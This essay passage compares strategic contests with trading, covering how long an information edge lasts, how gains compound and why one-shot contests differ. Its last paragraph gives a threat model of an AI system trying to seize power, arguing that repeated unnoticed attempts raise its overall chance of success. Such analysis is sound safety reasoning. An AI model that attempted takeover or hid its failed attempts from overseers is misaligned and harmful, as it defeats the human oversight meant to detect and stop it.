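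Strategic contests differ from trading mainly because they have no market price. An insider's orders move a price that everyone can see, so rivals can learn part of the secret without discovering its source. In war, the other side may learn nothing for years. Germany kept using its Enigma cipher machines until 1945 without realising how many of the messages the Allies were reading. The advantage from privileged information could therefore last much longer in strategy than in trading. But without a price that reflects the opponent's expectations, it is harder for the informed side to know whether a planned move would surprise the opponent.

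A small advantage could also grow in strategic contests in a way that market limits would prevent for an AI trader. A country that captures a port or a factory can use it in the next battle, and a company that drives out a rival can use the extra profits against others. In trading, more capital adds nothing once a trader has taken all the money on offer.

A strategic contest may happen only once. A trader with a small edge can use it over many trades and will probably come out ahead, but a general with a 55% chance of winning a decisive battle still has a 45% chance of losing the war. The trader can also bet a small fraction of their wealth or skip a doubtful trade. An invasion can't be scaled down like a bet, and a defender can't always decline to fight.

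The risk from an AI system that tried to seize power would therefore depend partly on how many chances it had. If people would notice a failed attempt and shut the system down, it would need a high chance of success the first time. If failures went unnoticed, even a 5% chance of success on each attempt would give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.
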